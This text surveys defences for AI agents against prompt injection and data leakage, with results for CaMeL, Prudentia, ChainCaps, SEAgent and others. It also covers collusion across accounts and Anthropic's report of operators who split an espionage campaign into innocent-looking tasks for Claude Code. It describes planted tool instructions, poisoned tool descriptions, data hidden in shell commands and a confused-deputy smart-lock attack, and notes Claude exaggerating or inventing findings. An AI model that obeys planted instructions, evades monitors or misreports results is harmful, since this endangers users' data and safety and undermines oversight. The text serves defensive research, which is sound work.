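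Two choices in the test helped produce the result of zero successful attacks. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were correct for exactly these attacks. They also removed some successes from the benchmark's count, including attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions. The benchmark had counted three successes against Fides with checks.

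Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on four benchmarks with the model Qwen3-max. The first pair of columns shows the attacks that succeeded, and the second pair shows the ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Benchmark | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (planted text) | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| ASB (planted text and false memories) | 40.2% | 10.4% | 71.5% | 45.3% |
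| AgentLAB (attacks over many steps) | 76.3% | 35.2% | 62.4% | 40.1% |
| MCPTox (poisoned tool descriptions) | 38.1% | 12.3% | 67.2% | 44.4% |

CaMeL also took 12.95 times as long as an unprotected agent in Li and colleagues' timing test. Its design assumes that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so the test in the last row is outside its scope. Li and colleagues used CaMeL as a baseline for their own defence, and its developers might have obtained better results from CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the restricted form of Python in which the plans are written. Features such as exceptions that redirect a program midway make it hard to prove what a plan will do, and the paper recommends a smaller language built for security.

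The rival defence, ToolFence, ties permission to the details of a call. If the user asks for one payment of 100 dollars to a company called BillPay, the system creates a single-use permission for that recipient and amount. A planted request to pay Mallory 100 dollars uses the same tool and amount but is blocked because the recipient is different. On AgentDojo, ToolFence also stopped all attacks, completed 64.3% of the tasks and took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent. When a legitimate step has no permission, an isolated language model decides whether to grant one, so that part of the protection again depends on a model that can make mistakes.

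### Asking the user

When a label check refuses a call, the system can ask the user to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the fair comparison for such systems is with agents that ask before every consequential action, as some commercial ones do. They count how many approvals an agent needs in the tasks it completes, and how many tasks it completes without any. Their agent, Prudentia, uses the same label checks as Fides but tells the planner what the labels and policies are. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs to and which calls it plans to make afterwards. The table gives AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

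| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| asks when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, the gap in approvals was wider. Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of the tasks, while Fides needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%. On WASP, a test with simulated websites, Prudentia stopped every attack without asking for approval. The agent's tasks were to comment or vote on a post, which it could do without reading anything that strangers had written.

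Prudentia avoids some approval requests by asking the user to endorse a whole text instead of individual actions. Suppose a harmless email contains a list of ten jobs for the agent. If the agent reads the email as untrusted, it needs approval for each action. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email, which makes it trusted, and then do all ten. The user answers once but has to judge the whole text. If an attacker has planted an eleventh job and she overlooks it, the agent will treat it as her instruction.

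The consequences are larger than they look because Kolluri and colleagues let a message pass if it satisfies either the reader rule or the trust rule. Either all its recipients may read the data, or the agent decided to send it using trusted data alone. The second condition assumes that, without an attacker, the user means what she asks for. After a mistaken endorsement, it also lets the planted job send private data to anyone. Even without an attack, an agent that has read only trusted files may attach too much to a message, and the label check will let the message through.

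Prudentia doesn't let users lower the secrecy of data in advance. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, which they think a user can judge better when she sees the specific tool call. ChainCaps allows exemptions through signed tokens. Each token works once, for one destination and for data with one history. An attacker can't forge or reuse a token, but somebody still has to decide when to issue it.

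In both systems, the hardest cases go back to a person, and Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see many requests start to approve them without thinking. Their experiments assume a user who approves every legitimate call and stops every planted one, so the approval counts measure how often the system interrupts the user, not how well the user decides.

### Influence through the agent's choices

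Labels don't track what an agent reveals through its decisions, such as the scheduling assistant's choice of slot. Pandey and colleagues proved that no monitor that examines one run at a time can catch such leaks without false alarms. The guarantee from Costa and colleagues covers only data that the agent copies or transforms, a property they call explicit secrecy.

Costa and colleagues propose limiting the influence of hidden data on decisions by letting the planner ask the quarantined model questions that allow only certain answers. For example, the planner can ask whether any of three emails contains a meeting request. The answer is yes or no, so its label records that it can carry only one bit. A policy may let the planner act on such an answer even though it comes from untrusted or private text, because a yes or no can't contain an instruction.

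However, labels don't track the total amount of information released. When the system combines two labels, it takes the less restricted of the two answer types, so under Costa and colleagues' rule, fourteen yes-or-no answers together still count as yes or no. Fourteen such answers can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possibilities, enough to identify a four-digit PIN. This is cardinal aggregation again, and preventing it requires a running total of the bits released, similar to a privacy budget. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

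### Wrong labels and unwatched paths

Everything above depends on the labels being right. Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with three sets of tool descriptions, which the monitor uses to determine what each tool reads and where it can send data.

| Descriptions | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
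| written naively | 27.3% | 50% |

These percentages equal 11, 10 and 3 out of 11, so the test may have been small, but the drop is large. The naive descriptions let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the descriptions limits the method more than its speed or the choice of model does.

Even careful people have to guess at some labels. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, though someone may have forwarded it to others. If an owner marks a document as trusted because a detector found no planted instructions in it, a fixed rule that uses that label is only as reliable as the detector. Schneider and colleagues want a central security team to set minimum levels because developers tend to write the most permissive policy that lets their tool run smoothly.

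Ntousakis tries to reduce the work by labelling tools instead of data. His system, SAMOS, stands between the agent and its tools and labels each tool high or low for what it reads and what it writes. In the GitHub attack, reading the public issue marks the session as low, and SAMOS then blocks access to the private repository. The same rule would stop a developer from reading a public bug report and then fixing the bug in private code. Some tools read both public and private repositories, so the developer has to split them in two or make them report the secrecy of each file. Ntousakis demonstrates SAMOS only on this attack.

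A label may also describe how a tool's owner hopes it will behave. The catalogue that Schneider and colleagues use lists the tool for running shell commands as internal only. A shell can normally connect to the internet, so the label is accurate only if something outside the policy system blocks that access.

Shell commands were also among the main weaknesses of ChainCaps. Most of the attacks that still succeeded hid the movement of data inside commands or used planted instructions. An agent could write a script that contained restricted data and run it later, or pass data from one program to another within a single command. The monitor had access only to the shell call and its result, not to what happened in between. Jiang and colleagues suggest inspecting the shell's activity through the operating system, or watching the network for effects the monitor can't detect.

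## Accesses spread over several sessions, accounts or agents

A stateful check adds up only the accesses that its record attributes to the same party. A monitor that records every step, including those inside a shell command, can therefore miss a violation if it attributes the steps to different names.

Suppose the company with the 10,000-dollar approval limit now keeps a running total for each employee. Two colleagues who want the 18,000-dollar machine each enter an order for 9,000. Both totals stay below 10,000, and no manager sees the purchase. A running total for each supplier would exceed the limit, unless the supplier bills through two subsidiaries. Whatever the company counts by, someone may be able to split a purchase so that each total stays under the limit.

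### Two users under one limit

Limits on collections have the same weakness. Suppose a staff directory limits each user to 300 entries. Two users who take 250 each are within the limit, but if only 50 of their entries are the same, they hold 450 between them. To guarantee that 100 users never hold more than 300 together, the owner would have to limit each of them to three entries or give everyone the same 300.

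Query auditing fails in the same way if the auditor keeps a separate history for each user. In the research institute's salary table, one analyst asks for the total for all women and another for the total for women outside Physics. Each history contains one harmless query, but the analysts can work out Cruz's salary by sharing their answers and subtracting one from the other. Lecture slides on database security from the University of Waterloo note that keeping each user's history takes substantial resources and fails when users collude, and that aggregation can take place outside the database, through people talking to each other.

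Privacy budgets limit what each account can learn, but privacy loss still accumulates across accounts. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) studies services that search a customer's documents and pass the best matches to a language model. Such a service can add random noise to the match scores to cap each account's total privacy loss, ε, at, say, 1. An attacker who controls *k* accounts with access to the same documents can combine their results. By advanced composition, the joint ε then grows roughly with √*k*, although no account exceeds its own budget. The last column of the table shows how certain an attacker who starts at 50% could become that a particular document is in the collection, ignoring the small allowance δ.

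| Accounts | Joint ε, main term | Joint ε, full bound | Greatest certainty under the full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 50 | 7.07 | 10.7 | 99.998% |

Burnat quotes the figures in the second column. The full bound in the same paper has another term, which matters more as the number of accounts grows. In simulated attacks, the attacker's success rose with √*k* as predicted.

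The provider can't observe the pooling because it happens after the answers have left the service. Burnat proposes an audit that certifies a joint ε for groups up to a declared size. The certificate gives no guarantee if the real group is larger, and the method for estimating group size is unreliable against accounts that an attacker deliberately makes behave differently. The certificate also covers only the search, not what the language model reveals when it writes the answer.

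### One record for everyone

The owner can instead keep a single record, as if all users were one person. The auditor then refuses the total for women outside Physics whoever asks for it, so users gain nothing by colluding. But one honest user's questions now limit which answers the others can get. In the ten-person salary table, all the analysts together can get at most nine totals that are not combinations of each other. Privacy budgets have the same problem. *DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) points out that an outside researcher who asks first can use up a shared budget that the company's own analysts need.

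A shared record also makes refusals more revealing. Simulatable auditing relies on each user being able to predict his own refusals, which he can't do when they depend on his colleagues' queries. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for privacy budgets. If a system gives each user a separate budget and adds a shared limit, the separate guarantees can fail even when nobody colludes. Other users choose their queries after seeing their own results, so those results can affect when the shared limit runs out.

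Zhang and He's system, DProvDB, avoids some of the waste by coordinating the noise. Suppose two analysts ask for the same count, and the owner wants one answer to have a typical error of 10 and the other a typical error of 20. If the system draws the noise separately, the analysts can combine their answers and reduce the error to about 8.9, which is better than either should have. DProvDB instead produces the less accurate answer by adding further noise, with a typical error of 17.3, to the more accurate one, so combining the two reveals nothing beyond the more accurate answer. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) formalizes this as a requirement that no group of analysts may learn more than the budget of its most privileged member allows.

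Coordinated noise helps when analysts want the same statistics, but questions about different statistics still use up more of the overall limit. Zhang and He also assume that the owner knows each analyst, has assigned each one a privilege level, and can rely on a legal duty not to share results, none of which the operator of an open internet service can assume.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, is drafting a way for advertisers to measure whether their advertisements lead to purchases. The user's browser stores which advertisements she saw and deducts from a privacy budget whenever a site requests a report. If each site has its own budget, colluding sites can pool their budgets, but if all sites share one budget, somebody could register hundreds of sites and use up every visitor's budget, leaving honest advertisers with no measurements.

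Tholoniat and colleagues keep the single budget and add quotas for the sites that show advertisements and the sites that sell things. They also limit how many sites' quotas a single user action can activate. An attacker then needs many actions by real people, and registering more sites doesn't help. The W3C draft has adopted this method. Two of the researchers edit the draft, so the adoption is weak evidence of independent approval, though the discussion was public.

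### Splitting the data between servers

Designs that protect data from the companies that store it depend even more directly on an assumption about collusion. Suppose the institute stores salaries with two companies so that neither can read them. For each salary, it gives company 1 a random number below 1,000 and company 2 the salary minus that number, plus 1,000 if the result is negative.

| Name | Salary | Company 1 stores | Company 2 stores |
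|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 72 | 41 | 31 |
| Boyd | 65 | 903 | 162 |
| Cruz | 88 | 250 | 838 |
| Last three digits of the total | 225 | 194 | 31 |

Each company's column looks random. Each company adds up its column and returns the last three digits of the sum, and the user adds the two results, 194 and 31, to get the true total of 225. But if the companies exchange columns, they can work out every salary, and no check at either company can prevent that.

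*Privacy-Preserving Computation and Verification of Aggregate Queries on Outsourced Databases* (2009) describes a version of its design with several service providers that stays secure when up to *k* dishonest providers collude. The data owner still has to guess how many will collude. The design also does not stop an analyst from subtracting one total from another.

### Memory that outlasts the record

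An AI agent can also carry information from one session to the next while its monitor starts again with an empty record. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give the example of a web search whose result tells the agent to grant location access at the next request. If the agent remembers the instruction but the monitor has cleared its record, nothing in the record shows that an outsider influenced the next action. Keeping the record forever causes false alarms. For example, a user who searches the web and later asks for a photo would trigger one because the record connects the two requests.

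The SEAgent system represents each run as a graph, with arrows for the flow of information between users, agents, tools and databases. After each run it clears the graph and the agent's memory of the conversation. When the next request arrives, a separate language model selects the earlier messages and tool results that the agent needs, and SEAgent restores them with the arrows that show where they came from. The selecting model may only copy stored entries, so it can't hide the source of a stranger's instruction by rewriting it as its own note.

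The selection sometimes loses something the agent needed. On API-Bank, a set of tasks that require tools, an agent that kept its whole history made the correct call in 73.0% of cases and SEAgent in 68.3%. On tasks with two tools, the full-history agent scored 74.4% and SEAgent 50.0%, but SEAgent did slightly better than the full-history agent with one tool and clearly better with three or more.

### Borrowing another agent's permissions

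When one agent can ask another for help, the helper's permissions matter too. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the system's billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy called this the confused deputy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) deals with the same failure in software for building agents.

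Ji and colleagues demonstrate such an attack across two agents in a smart home. A user installs a web search agent from an outside source. Hidden instructions make it ask the smart lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent does and follows the request. A per-access check on the unlocking shows a trusted agent using its own tool. A search agent without hidden instructions can cause the same result if it reads a web page with a planted instruction.

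SEAgent refuses any call to a tool above low sensitivity if the graph contains a path from an unverified agent to that tool, no matter how many trusted agents are in between. In the smart home, it refuses the call because a path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the lock.

Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent, and their introduction includes confused deputies in that claim. But their measurements, on the benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo, covered instructions planted in tool results and databases. They found no large benchmark for confused deputies and worked through only the front door case. Their tests with several agents left out the labels and rules and measured only speed and task success, so nobody knows how much honest delegation the rule would block. For example, it would stop an unverified travel agent from asking the calendar agent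 to enter a flight if the owner rates calendar changes above low sensitivity.

Agents can also pool their permissions openly. Ji and colleagues describe a known attack on Android phones in which two apps work together, one that can read the user's mail credentials and another that can reach the internet. A rule that limits each agent to two of three dangerous abilities therefore has to apply to the combined abilities of all agents that can message each other.

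### Several agents with one piece each

Some organisations give each department its own agent with its own data. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes a questioner who gets customer numbers and names from one agent, purchases from another and insurance claims from a third. The questioner learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and concludes that John is worried about his heart.

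They tested this in 119 invented scenarios with harmless and sensitive versions of the questions. They gave the questioner, an agent based on Qwen3-32B, a correct plan of whom to ask for what, so the results approximate the worst case. The table gives the share of sensitive cases in which the questioner failed to learn the secret, and then the share of harmless tasks it completed.

| What each answering agent used | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
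|---|---|---|---|
| its own data | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| also a list of sensitive combinations and its own past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| also an estimate of what the questioner already knows | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| pooled histories and a vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The 31.1% in the first row probably doesn't reflect any protection. The questioner failed on the same share of harmless tasks, and the two rates also match for Gemini. It seems these agents refused almost nothing and the questioner failed because of its own mistakes.

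For Qwen and Gemini, a record of their own past questions hardly helped. Asking them to estimate what the questioner knew stopped most leaks but caused more failures on harmless tasks. When the agents pooled their histories and a single vote could block an answer, they stopped nearly as many leaks and completed more of the harmless tasks. Even then, they got both the sensitive case and its harmless partner right in only 53% to 62% of pairs. The questioner also used one name throughout. If he had used a different account for each agent, the agents would first have had to work out that the questions belonged together.

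### A campaign divided into small tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company believes used the same method on a large scale. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, and the company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

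According to the report, the operators' software divided each attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own. The operators also posed as staff of security firms that were testing a client's defences. The software tracked the attack and combined the results of many sessions, so the model instances doing the jobs lacked the wider context. Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

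Outsiders can check very little of this. The report names no victims and includes no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies could search for in their own logs. It doesn't reproduce the requests, so readers can't judge how innocent each one looked on its own. The estimate that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work is based on Anthropic's interpretation of its own usage data. The organisations and authorities Anthropic notified could compare the account with their records, and an independent reviewer could check more if Anthropic opened its logs. Anthropic has an interest in the story because it sells AI and recommends it for cyber defence, but it also admits that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them.

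### What a better record costs

Verifying users' identities makes it harder to open extra accounts. An attacker can easily open 50 accounts if each requires only an email address, and much less easily if each requires a passport. But verification doesn't stop two real colleagues from sharing what each has learned. It also takes anonymity away from people with good reasons to want it, such as a patient asking about an illness.

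An owner can detect people who collect slowly or together by keeping access records for longer and pooling them across users. But to find out that two users hold 450 directory entries between them, the owner has to store what every user has read. That log is itself a sensitive collection. An analyst's past queries show what she is investigating, much as a research agent's web searches can reveal what its company's documents say. Anyone who steals the log, or has permission to read it, gets a combined view that the policy denies to ordinary users.

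Owners can reduce this burden by storing less. DProvDB keeps one running figure for each analyst and each stored statistic instead of a full log of queries. That is enough to enforce a privacy budget, but an auditor of exact totals needs to know which people each query covered. The W3C design keeps the record on the user's device, which works because each browser protects only its own user's data. Owners can also delete some access records when the data is no longer sensitive. A network operator can delete the log of who read a failure report after engineers repair the circuit, but an army needs to keep the log for a troop list because the list stays sensitive for much longer.

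Pooling records between companies would reduce privacy the most. Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models, so if a group gave half of its jobs to another company's model, each company's records would show only half of the campaign. To detect this, the companies would have to compare what their customers ask, and nearly all of those customers are innocent. Anthropic says it notified industry partners after its investigation. Sharing findings about known attackers exposes far fewer people, but it can begin only after one company has noticed something in its own records.
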